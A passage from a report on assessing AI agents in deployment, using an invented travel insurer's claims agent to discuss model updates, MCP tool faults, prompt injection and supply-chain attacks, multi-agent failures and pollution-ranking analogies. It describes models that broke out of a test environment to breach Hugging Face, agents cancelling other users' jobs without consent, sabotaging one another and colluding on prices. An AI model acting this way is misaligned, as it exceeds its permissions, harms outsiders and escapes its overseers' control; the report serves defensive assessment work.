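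A supplier can also change the model's weights, filters or hidden instructions while keeping the product's name, sometimes without telling its customers. Some suppliers offer dated versions that they promise to keep fixed for a time, and the insurer should use one if it can. It needs to check whether the promise covers filters and instructions as well as weights.

To detect silent changes, the insurer can regularly run a fixed set of past claims, for which it knows the correct payments, through the agent. The set has to be large. Suppose the agent pays 2% of claims wrongly and an update raises this to 3%, adding 100 wrong payments a month. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test at the 5% level, the insurer would need about 3,800 claims for each version. With only 200 claims, it would expect about four errors before the update and six after, a difference that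 could easily be due to chance. Running the same claims through both versions helps because staff can focus on those where the payment changed.

An announced upgrade needs testing too, even if the new version is better overall. After finding that the business-skills data had contributed to dishonesty, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 without the component that contained that data. The component had also covered robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic reported that the new model was markedly more honest when acting as an agent, but somewhat less robust to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Omitting the component may have caused both changes.

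Anthropic's safeguards closed the gap in practice, so a customer would need to know whether they were active on its own connection. For the hypothetical insurer, such an upgrade might make payments more reliable but also make it easier for a hostile bill to extract another patient's records, which testing only the payments would miss.

A supplier may also withdraw a model, as happened to the start-up Belo. The invented insurer receives about 330 claims a day. If its staff could settle 100 a day by hand, ten days without the model would leave a backlog of about 2,300 claims, and some of the travellers affected might be waiting for treatment. A second supplier would help only if the insurer had already tested that supplier's model, and many other companies might be trying to switch to it on the same day.

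Before approving the agent, an assessor should require the insurer to have:

- a record of the exact model version used on each claim, kept at least until the six months for disputes have passed
- a contract that promises notice of changes to weights, filters and standing instructions, with time to test them
- access to the old version until the new one has passed tests for both correct payment and privacy, using the agent's real instructions and tools
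- a fallback that staff have tried out, whether another model or manual processing.

A small insurer may not be able to obtain the contract terms. In that case, testing more often and lowering the limit on payments made without human approval would reduce the damage an unannounced change could do.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to change models. A fine-tuned version is tied to one base model, so the insurer would have to fine-tune the replacement and repeat the tests, including those for triggers. The same data may affect the new model differently, as the experiments on trait transfer suggest. Davis and colleagues point out that companies building on a supplier's model may be legally responsible for failures even though they have little control over it. They add that the EU's AI Act leaves unclear how much a company can modify a model before it takes on further obligations. An insurer considering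 fine-tuning should first get legal advice and check whether putting the same information in its policy store would work just as well.

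## Assessing tools and connected services

The hypothetical insurer's claims agent would depend on tools to find current prices, read policies and make payments even if its model never changed. All of the insurer's declared connections except the commercial model are tools, and other people write, run and change most of them.

### How an agent uses a tool

Before a model can use a tool, the software around it provides the tool's name, a short description of what the tool does, and the inputs the tool needs. The description of the insurer's price-lookup server might be "Returns the usual price of a medical treatment", with fields for a treatment code, a country and a date. To settle a claim for a broken wrist in Spain, the model selects the tool based on this description and writes a request with those three values. The software sends the request to the server, which returns text such as "€200".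 That text becomes part of the model's input, and the model uses it to decide whether to pay the bill or query it.

The model never sees the program that produced the price. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that a model chooses its tools solely from their descriptions, and that the usual standard for these connections has no built-in check that the descriptions are accurate.

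That standard is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It defines how an application requests a list of tools, calls one and receives the result, so a company can build one connection to its service for many different agents. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools this way, and it can run on the user's computer or someone else's. The project released the current version of the protocol on 28 July 2026 and reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

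The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that applications set time limits on tool calls, log them, and let a person refuse them. It requires applications to treat a server's descriptions of how its tools behave, such as a claim that a tool only reads data, as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Much of this is advice to programmers, so an assessor has to check whether a particular application follows it.

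### Information, actions and control

A tool can affect an outcome through the information it supplies. Suppose the invented agent questions any charge more than 20% above the price it looks up. If the usual price of a wrist X-ray is €200, the agent questions bills above €240. If the price lookup tool starts returning the highest price in the region, €300, instead of the usual one, the agent will accept bills of up to €360. No component has failed, and every test of the model still gives the same result.

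The returned text may also contain a hidden instruction. How much harm this could do depends on the agent's other tools, so a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog treats risk as a property of the whole session rather than of any single server. The post quotes a suggestion that no session should combine reading private data, seeing untrusted content and sending information out. Assessing tools one at a time would miss that the insurer's agent can do all three: it reads medical records, receives text from strangers and can email anyone.

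Stein (2026) argues in *How are AI agents used?* that a mistaken or misaligned agent can act only through the tools it has. A €500 limit enforced by the insurer's payment service would therefore hold even if the model behaved badly. Stein sorted 177,436 public tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something. Tools that change something grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of them were for medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool.

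After an insurer approves a tool, someone else can usually still change it, whether the tool's owner, one of the owner's suppliers, or a thief with the owner's password. When a tool runs on the supplier's computers, a change takes effect immediately. A package installed on the insurer's own computer changes only when a person or an automatic process updates it, but it may be able to open any file and use any connection available on that computer.

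### Faults in public tool servers

The study by Shi and colleagues is the most useful measurement for an assessor because it compares what a model reads about a tool with what the tool does. They took 2,214 MCP servers written in Python from several online marketplaces and extracted 19,200 tools. For each tool, their software gathered the description and the underlying code, including code the tool relied on elsewhere in the program.

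The researchers then had an AI model compare each tool's description with its code. Because a model's answers tend to follow the framing of the question, they asked it once whether the two were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent. If the answers conflicted, they used a further prompt to decide between them. In a hand-labelled sample, asking only about consistency found 47% of the faulty tools. Asking only about inconsistency found all of them, but about a fifth of the tools it flagged were fine. The combined method found 97%, and 96% of the tools it flagged were faulty.

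By this method, 1,907 tools (9.93%) had a description that did not match their code, and 775 servers (35%) had at least one such tool. For example, one tool described as providing weather forecasts looked up exchange rates. Another 2,170 tools had no description. The most common fault was a description that overstated what the tool could do (35.4% of cases). About a quarter of cases involved undisclosed side effects, such as changing stored data or sending information elsewhere.

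In the hand-labelled sample, 8 of the 200 tools that the software had flagged were fine, and 5 of the 200 it had cleared were faulty. If the same rates held for all the tools with descriptions, the software would have wrongly flagged about 76 and missed about 380, so 9.93% is probably a little low. The mismatches could have any cause, and many may be due only to out-of-date documentation. About 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the faulty tools.

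*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often servers change, using the full public MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these had rewritten a description, which could be a correction. But 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host, and the protocol does not notify existing users when this happens. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, although neither the registry nor a user's software could distinguish a routine move from a hostile takeover. The registry does not record the tools' definitions, so these figures would not include changes to the tools themselves.

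Kraishan also scanned the code of 14,353 servers. After correction for false alarms, about 7.6% had a serious weakness, usually because they were open to the network without proper access controls. A server's popularity was a poor guide to its safety. The scan found no tool descriptions with hidden instructions for the model, although it would have missed disguised ones.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which 40.55% offered their tools without requiring a login. Most of the open servers the researchers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

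All three studies cover servers that anyone can find, including hobby projects. A supplier with a contract and a reputation to protect may do much better, so the insurer should not assume a 10% chance that its price-lookup server is faulty. The figures still justify checking that the tool behaves as described, before approval and again afterwards.

### Stolen access tokens at Salesloft Drift

In August 2025, attackers copied data from many companies' accounts with Salesforce, a service that stores customer records. They got in through Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot product for business websites. Drift connected to its customers' other software using access tokens, digital keys that let one program use another on somebody's behalf.

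Salesloft confirmed that attackers had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. The security news site Krebs on Security (2025) reported Google's findings that the data thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August and did not involve any flaw in Salesforce. Up to 700 Salesloft customers were affected, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations*.

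An assessor who tested only the chatbot's model would have learned whether it answered visitors accurately and refused improper requests. The model could have passed every test and the attack could still have succeeded, because the attackers used the tokens directly, without having to deceive the model. An assessor of the deployed system would have asked what the tokens gave access to. The tokens evidently allowed someone to copy customer records in bulk, which a website chatbot may never need to do. Narrower permissions could have made the stolen tokens less useful, though they would not have prevented the theft.

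The case also shows how slowly customers may learn of a problem. Krebs on Security noted that Salesloft's first notice, on 20 August, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning the stolen tokens. The thefts had begun 12 days earlier. On 28 August, Google's researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, extended their warning to every token connected to Drift, because the attackers had also used its connection to email. Wiz, a cloud security company, reported that Google switched off Drift's connection to its Workspace products. This was sensible, but customers who relied on the connection had to work without it.

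### An altered email package

Postmark sends emails on behalf of companies. In September 2025, somebody impersonated it by publishing a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software. The package let AI assistants send emails. Postmark said that it was not involved, and that the impostor built trust over 15 versions before releasing version 1.0.16, which secretly copied emails to an outside server.

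Koi, the security firm that discovered the change, counted about 1,500 downloads a week and guessed from this that 300 organisations were affected. Koi sells a product that detects such packages. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the altered version to 17 September, so the 15 harmless versions may have been released over only two days, although Koi describes a tool that developers had come to rely on every day.

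A model-only assessment would have found nothing wrong, because the assistant asked the tool to send an email, the email went out, and the tool reported success. The whole system would have passed even a thorough test if the assessor had used version 1.0.15. To catch the change, somebody had to review the new version before installing it, or send test emails and check the mail log for unexpected recipients. The package's author deleted it from npm after Koi got in touch, but copies already on users' computers would have kept working.

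The OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Supply Chain Attack Exploits MCP Server Lookalikes* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes a campaign in which attackers used imitation MCP servers to steal credentials. Researchers observed the campaign over four months.

### When the models under test reached Hugging Face

A connected system can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, the models got into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs a public library of AI models.

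Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and did not yet know whose model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had reduced their safeguards for a test of their full ability, and the models had searched for the answers.

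OpenAI called its test environment "highly isolated". The models were supposed to use the network only to install software, through a service that OpenAI ran internally. But that service could reach the internet, and the models found a way to use it. The scoping error was to assume that the models could affect only what was inside the test environment. A list of their permitted connections would have included only the internal service, and would have missed Hugging Face and the many other systems that the service could reach.

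OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" the environment. But it was evaluating whether the models could exploit flaws in software, so it was unwise to assume that they would find none in the software that separated them from the internet. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had restricted the service to one purpose, and that the models got past the restriction by using flaws nobody knew about. An assessor could still have recorded that the restriction depended on that software, without being able to predict any particular flaw.

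OpenAI also had signs that the boundary was not holding. According to OpenAI's account, an internal team saw the models using the internet without permission in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The models later reached Hugging Face and several other outside services.

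The evaluation tested ability, so it could not show how the models would behave in other settings. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than 100-fold. It also estimated that its existing monitors, which were not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both figures come from OpenAI's own retrospective work, but they suggest that the set-up around the models mattered a great deal.

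Tests of the hypothetical insurer's claims agent could affect outsiders. If a test copy still had the live keys for payments and email, it could respond to 200 made-up claims by making 200 real payments or sending false diagnoses to real hospitals. The assessor should connect the copy to dummy services before the first test and check the network log afterwards for any traffic that left the test environment.

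### Five checks for a tool

For each tool in the inventory, an assessor can check what permissions it has, who owns it, whether changes to it are announced, how it behaves when it fails, and which systems it can reach. The table applies these checks to the invented insurer's price-lookup server, and the findings are also invented.

| Check | Questions to ask | Findings for the price-lookup server |
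|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What can the agent do through the tool, and what data does it send? | The agent can only read prices, but some requests contain patients' names |
| Ownership | Who runs the tool, who can change it, and who at the insurer is responsible for it? | A supplier runs it under contract, strangers own the web pages behind some prices, and nobody at the insurer is responsible |
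| Change notice | Which changes must the supplier announce, and how far ahead? | 30 days for new software, nothing for new sources of prices |
| Failure behaviour | What does the agent do when the tool is unavailable, slow or wrong? | It sometimes pays without checking the price |
| Reachable systems | What can the tool reach, and what can the agent do after reading its reply? | The server reads the open web, and the agent can then pay and send email |

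The assessor reads 500 logged requests and finds that 12 include a patient's name, because the agent sometimes fills in an optional notes field. The insurer had left this server outside its privacy boundary because it understood that the server received only treatment codes, so it now has to include the server. At that rate, somebody who read only ten requests would have had a 78% chance of seeing no names. Removing the notes field would stop the agent from sending names this way in future, but the supplier may still hold the earlier requests.

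The insurer should name a member of staff who receives the supplier's notices and can switch the server off. It also needs to know who at the supplier can release a new version, and whether an attacker could release one with a single stolen password.

*Change notice.* A contract can require the supplier to report changes, but the supplier will not report those it fails to notice or thinks too small to mention. MCP servers can notify an application when their list of tools changes, but a new source of prices behind the same tool would not alter the list. When the insurer approves the server, it can save the tool's description, input fields and host address. If any of these changes, it can block the connection until somebody has reviewed the change. Kraishan recommends a similar check on hosts and installed packages. To detect changes in prices, the insurer could look up the same 50 treatments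 every day and compare the results with prices it has confirmed independently. If the wrist X-ray were among them, the insurer would see the jump from €200 to €300 within a day.

*Failure behaviour.* The assessor disconnects the server from a test copy of the system and runs 100 ordinary claims. The agent passes 70 to a member of staff and pays the other 30 without a price. At about 330 claims a day, a one-day failure of the live server would lead to about 100 unchecked payments. Instructing the model to wait might help, but a rule in the payment software that blocks any claim without a valid price would be more reliable. The assessor should repeat the test with slow replies, prices of zero and prices from last year, because a wrong answer may produce no error message. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 41.6% of 640 working MCP servers had vanished within three days. A paid supplier should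 be much steadier than these public servers, but the agent still needs a safe response to even a rare failure.

Because the server takes some prices from web pages, a stranger could put text into the agent's input. The assessor can test for this by putting a harmless instruction in a test reply, such as a request to email a dummy address, and checking whether the agent follows it. An agent that passes a few such tests might still follow a cleverer instruction. It would be safer for the insurer's software to pass the model only a number, a currency code and a date from the server's reply. MCP lets a server specify the form of its replies, and applications can reject any that do not fit. Somebody could still publish a false price, so the software should also send a claim to a member of staff when the price differs sharply from the previous month's.

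## Assessing interactions with other agents

Hospitals' billing agents may change their bills in response to the hypothetical insurer's refusals. Testing the claims agent on last year's bills would miss this because those bills are fixed.

### A starfish removed from a rocky shore

An ecological experiment from the 1960s shows how much a study of one member of a group can miss. Paine (1966), in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*, described a site at Mukkaw Bay, Washington State, where the starfish *Pisaster ochraceus* was a leading predator. From June 1963 he kept a strip of rock about 8 metres long and 2 metres high free of the starfish, left the adjacent strip alone as a control, and counted the larger animals and seaweeds on both.

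The control strip looked the same throughout. On the cleared strip, barnacles occupied 60% to 80% of the available space by September, and by the following June mussels and goose barnacles were crowding them out. The number of species fell from 15 to 8. Most of the seaweeds had disappeared or were disappearing for lack of bare rock, and the chitons and larger limpets left. The cleared strip also lost a sponge and the sea slug that grazed on it, although the starfish eats neither.

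Paine had recorded more than 1,000 items of the starfish's food, but even a complete record of its diet would not have included the sponge. The starfish helped the sponge indirectly, by eating animals that would otherwise have covered the rock. Paine had to remove the starfish and observe the rest of the shore to discover this.

The result also depends on which species are counted. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, point out that Paine's figures cover only species living directly on the rock, while mussel beds shelter many others. At nearby Tatoosh Island, a count of the whole community gives about 45 species where starfish are present and more than 300 where they are absent and mussels take over.

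An assessor can borrow only Paine's method, which is in effect an isolation run on a whole group, continued long enough to reveal indirect effects. His results are not evidence about AI, because he had one cleared strip and one control, and the species were competing for space on rock. The results give no reason to think that a group of AI agents has a member like the starfish, or that removing an agent would make the group worse.

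### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals can fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents that should be competing can cooperate instead (collusion). The insurer's own agents might miscoordinate, while its claims agent and a hospital's billing agent are more likely to come into conflict. Several hospitals' agents might collude by settling on the same inflated price.

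Agents can collude without a secret agreement. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which agents sold the same product. Even when they could not message one another, they matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Testing one seller alone would have shown only an agent trying to make a profit.

Agents can also waste a shared resource because they reason alike. In one experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts chose between service A, which could complete six jobs, and service B, which could complete two. The agents did not know these limits. After learning that a job had succeeded at A, each agent could reasonably choose A, but if all nine did so, only six jobs finished and B went unused. If each had chosen A with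 81% probability, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average.

Errors can also spread through a group of agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a study of a chain of three agents that planned, carried out and criticised a task. A flawed plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

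Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the rules that bind the agents. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share an agreed set of rules, or the agents may meet with no common authority. An organisation can assemble and test all of its own agents, but it usually has to simulate agents that belong to unknown parties. The invented insurer could easily misjudge which situation it is in. If it designed its email process for human billing clerks, it would enter the third situation when the first hospital started using an agent, even if nothing changed at the insurer.

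### When a team leaves safety to someone else

Agents can fail as a group even when they share an owner and a goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model. One agent managed the project and divided the work among eight programmers. They repeated the comparison with five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

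In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27. That would bring the average cost to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

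With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, or 16 or 17 more missed patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others. An assessor could not have predicted these results by testing the single agent or by testing the team on another task.

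Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. They had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than the single agent. Across the five models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, which fell to about 4 once the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours.

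This is good evidence that missed checks explain much of the gap in the sepsis task. However, the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so something else could have influenced both the checking and the score. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

They also tried several remedies:

| Remedy | What changed | Result in the sepsis task |
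|---|---|---|
| Group chat | All nine agents could exchange messages | Partial improvement with two models |
| Review | Separate reviewers, the other programmers or the manager had to approve each part | No reliable improvement, even with instructions to look for safety problems |
| Shared responsibility | Every programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system | Did not close the gap |
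| Reporting to the manager | Programmers had to pass on any safety concern | Did not close the gap |
| Safety document | The manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| Safety lead | One programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file | Effective with three of the five models |
| Safety document and safety lead | Both of the above | Matched the single agent reliably |

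The combination also worked best in the recommender task, although an 8-point gap remained with one model. The document and the lead seem to work differently. The lead made testing and fixing more common, while the document had little effect on either and probably made the programmers more cautious in their own parts.

In a further test, agents wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom made unethical requests, such as help evading sanctions. One older model, Claude Opus 4.1, showed a clear gap between its teams and a single agent, and an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ethics scores above the single agent's.

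All the models came from one company, and a single agent's choice between safety and cost is a point of comparison, not necessarily the right choice. Still, the remedy is easy enough to try. If the hypothetical insurer split its claims agent into one agent that reads bills, one that checks policies and one that pays, it should make one of them responsible for correct payment overall and let that agent stop any claim. The insurer could then compare the three agents with the original one on the same claims.

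### Agents that work for different people

A safety lead has no authority over somebody else's agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different user but drew on the same resource. It used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In each scenario, it compared a team of these agents with a single coordinating agent that served every user. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when team members could communicate.

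| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team | Main problem in the team | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | Many agents never acted, and others spent the budget on work they did not finish | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for adding code to a software release | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Agents rarely put the most valuable changes first | Giving every agent the order of priority |
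| Fully booked clinic calendar | 84% of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 71% | Agents offered a later date instead of moving a routine appointment | Stricter booking instructions, which raised the team to 95% |
| Group food orders and travel bookings | Met a particular user's request about twice as often as the team | About half the coordinator's rate | Agents placed the order before reading messages | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages |

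Larger teams did worse with the computing budget. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents using the OpenAI and Alibaba models instead cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an assessor who looked only at the total score would have rewarded it.

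Communication did not always help. Opus 5 teams that could not communicate got only 7% of the best possible value from the computing budget. But in the clinic, they did better without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), though agents there could still read shared patient notes. For the group orders, other agents had nearly always sent the user's request to the agent placing the order, but the request appeared in that agent's input in only 47% to 67% of cases.

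A remedy that worked in one setting could fail in another. In reruns of failed group orders, Opus 5 teams met the request 47% of the time when only a lead could place the orders, compared with 46% when nothing had changed. Making the agent read its messages first raised the rate to 73%.

The coordinator had an advantage because it received every request directly, so lost information explains part of the gap. The scenarios also allowed useful compromises, whereas a hospital and an insurer often want opposite things from the same bill. AI models judged whether agents had consented to interference, and nobody checked those judgements against human ones. The main scores, however, came directly from logs.

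Anthropic tested sharper conflict by telling three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. The agents often sabotaged one another. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. An insurer that tested its agent against only one model could therefore get a very misleading result.

### Evidence from real use

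Incidents show that agents influence one another outside planned experiments. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, examines the breach of Hugging Face by models OpenAI was testing. The agents shared methods, and at least one gave its peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, and Anderson notes that the agents may already have been looking for ways to cheat when they found one another's messages. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary agents would lead each other to misbehave. Anderson also found almost no tests of groups of agents in the safety documents that developers publish with new models.

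In medical billing, the evidence is more about costs than behaviour. According to Emerson's *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (2026), the insurers' study that put the cost of AI-backed billing at $942 million attributed that cost to an excess of complex claims. As the headline suggests, hospitals think the insurers are winning. KFF's *The AI Arms Race in Administrative Health Care* (2026) describes hospitals using AI to bill and insurers using it to review and deny claims, and leaves open whether total spending will fall.

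Hospitals can also buy software intended to learn an insurer's habits and predict which claims it will refuse. *Why AI-driven payer intelligence is a revenue cycle imperative* (Seneviratne, 2026) promotes such tools, but it is a sponsored article and so isn't evidence that they work. None of these sources measures how a billing agent and a claims agent change each other's behaviour, so the invented insurer would have to test this itself.

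### A test plan for hospital billing agents

In the invented insurer's case, a wrist X-ray usually costs €200, and the claims agent queries bills above €240. Suppose a billing agent raises its price by 5% each time the insurer pays without a query, and returns to the last accepted price once a bill is queried. It charges €200, €210, €220.50 and €231.53, then tries €243.10 and gets a query. From then on it charges €231.53, almost 16% above the usual price, even though the claims agent has followed its rule on every bill. If the price-lookup server then recorded €231.53 as the usual price, the limit would rise to about €278, and another billing agent using the same method could raise its price further.

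The insurer cannot copy the hospitals' agents, so it should simulate several kinds with different goals and levels of ability. Recorded bills serve as the control because their contents are fixed, whereas an agent could adapt.

| Counterpart | Behaviour | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded bills | Never changes | How the claims agent performs without any reaction |
| Careful biller | Tries to bill accurately and corrects refused bills | Whether the insurer wrongly refuses honest claims |
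| Revenue-seeking biller | Seeks the highest payment for treatment that took place | Whether it learns the insurer's limits |
| Fraudster | Adds treatment that never happened | Whether it finds bills that nobody checks |
| Faulty biller | Sends duplicate, late or incomplete bills | Whether errors spread or the claims agent contains them |

The insurer should run the four simulated agents on models from at least three developers, including the developer of its own commercial model, because agents on the same model may share blind spots. It should also vary how much it tells hospitals about a refusal. Finally, it should vary whether hospitals learn separately or through one billing company, because a company that served 50 hospitals could learn from all their refusals.

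Four agents, three developers, two levels of explanation and two ways of learning give 48 combinations, or 1,440 runs at 30 runs each. The insurer could instead begin with one combination and change one feature at a time, which needs eight combinations and 240 runs, plus the control. This would miss some effects that arise only when two features change together. The insurer could also use simple programs like the 5% rule above to narrow the choice before paying for long runs with AI agents.

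Each run should last long enough for the billing agents to learn, for example 12 simulated months with 500 claims a month. The insurer should count each run, rather than each claim, as one observation, because what happens to one claim affects the next. A run of 6,000 claims is one example of how the agents might adapt, just as Paine's cleared strip was one example however many animals lived on it.

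*What to measure.* The test claims are made up, so the insurer knows the correct payment for each. It should measure overpayments, underpayments, wrongly refused claims and delays, and compare the first month with the last. Here are some invented results for the twelfth month:

| Bills and rule for queries | Overpaid claims | Valid claims refused or seriously delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded bills, query above 20% | 2% | 1% |
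| Revenue-seeking biller, query above 20% | 9% | 1% |
| Revenue-seeking biller, query above 10% | 4% | 6% |

At 10,000 claims a month, the stricter rule would prevent 500 overpayments but cause 500 more valid claims to be refused or seriously delayed. It is a clear improvement if the assessor counts only overpayments, but it may not be if the harm to those claimants is included.

Simulation may be enough if the results are acceptable with every simulated counterpart and the insurer keeps monitoring real bills. A live trial is necessary if the results depend heavily on which counterpart the real hospitals resemble, or if the insurer wants to raise the limit on payments its agent can make alone.

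The insurer should randomly assign whole hospitals to either the agent or staff. Assigning individual claims would let a hospital's billing agent apply what it learns from one group of claims to the other. For the same reason, hospitals that share a billing company should be in the same group. If hospitals learn the result of a bill after about a month, a three-month trial allows only two or three rounds of learning, so six months would be better. During the trial, staff should approve every refusal before it goes out, and the insurer should decide in advance what level of wrong payments would end the trial.

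After the trial, the insurer can look for bills that cluster just below its limits. If it normally receives about as many X-ray bills between €230 and €240 as between €240 and €250, a growing number in the lower range suggests that somebody has learned the rule. That could be an AI agent or a billing clerk, but the insurer would need to change the rule in either case.

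## Deciding how far upstream and downstream to go

Hospitals' billing agents run on models that other companies trained, using data from yet other sources. Downstream, a wrongly refused claim could leave a traveller in debt, which could affect their family. The invented insurer could follow these links for ever, so it needs a rule for stopping. Researchers who study the Chesapeake Bay have a method for ranking rivers by the harm they do, and an assessor could base the rule on a similar ranking.

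### Ranking rivers by the harm they do

Equal amounts of nitrogen from two rivers can have very different effects on the Bay. EPA (2014) explains how researchers compared the rivers when they prepared the 2010 limit on the Bay's pollution. They calculated each source's relative effectiveness by multiplying two numbers:

relative effectiveness = delivery factor × effect per delivered unit

The delivery factor is the share of the nitrogen that reaches tidal water after rivers and reservoirs have removed some. The effect per delivered unit is the change in the Bay's oxygen for each unit of nitrogen that arrives.

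The researchers estimated this effect with isolation runs on a computer model of the Bay. In each run they cut the pollution from one river basin to the lowest technically feasible level, whatever the cost, and kept every other basin at its historical level. They then divided the summer rise in the oxygen level of the Bay's deep water by the size of the cut. In EPA's example, cutting the pollution that reaches the Bay by 30 million pounds raises oxygen from 5 to 5.3 mg per litre, or 0.01 mg per litre for each million pounds. If only half the nitrogen from a distant town reached the Bay, cutting a million pounds at the town would raise oxygen by 0.005 mg per litre.

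Here are some of the results for nitrogen from wastewater. Each score is the change in oxygen, in micrograms per litre, for each million pounds at the source.

| Source | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Susquehanna River, Maryland | 9.39 | Short journey to the head of the Bay |
| Susquehanna River, New York | 5.60 | Same river, but a much longer journey |
| Eastern Shore, Virginia | 5.72 | Drains straight into the Bay, and currents carry the nitrogen north |
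| Upper James River, Virginia | 0.23 | Enters near the ocean, and currents carry the nitrogen out |

A pound of wastewater nitrogen from Maryland's part of the Susquehanna does about 41 times as much harm as a pound from the upper James. New York's nitrogen enters the Bay at the same place as Maryland's, so the difference between their scores should come almost entirely from delivery. That difference implies that New York's delivery factor is about 60% of Maryland's.

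EPA found no correlation between the size of a river basin and its effect per pound of nitrogen. The largest basin, the Susquehanna, and the smallest, Virginia's Eastern Shore, are both in the top group for effect per pound on the main Bay. A large basin can still do more harm in total because it sends more nitrogen.

Researchers have also done the reverse experiment, adding a small amount of pollution. *Dissolved Oxygen Effectiveness Factor* (Shenk, 2023) describes adding a million pounds of nitrogen to one basin, recording the change in oxygen, and repeating this for every basin. A pound from the Susquehanna had twice the effect of a pound from the Rappahannock and seven times that of a pound from the James. These figures are per pound delivered, which is partly why the gap is narrower than in EPA's scores.

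Wang, Linker and Shenk (2015), in *Using Geographically Isolated Loading Scenarios to Analyze Nitrogen and Phosphorus Exchanges*, did the same for 16 basins. A deep cut in pollution shows how much the Bay would gain from cleaning up a whole river, while a small addition shows the effect of one more unit at a particular level of pollution. Both results depend on the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues put its error at 20% to 30% by comparing its oxygen levels with measurements. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of two similar rivers but is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

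The ranking also affects how governments spend money. The Maryland Department of the Environment's *Chesapeake Bay 8-digit Watershed Relative Effectiveness for TN Reduction* assigns points to places according to their scores. The lower Susquehanna gets 15 points and Conewago Creek gets 5, since the same nitrogen reduction there would help the Bay about a third as much.

### Repairing one component at a time

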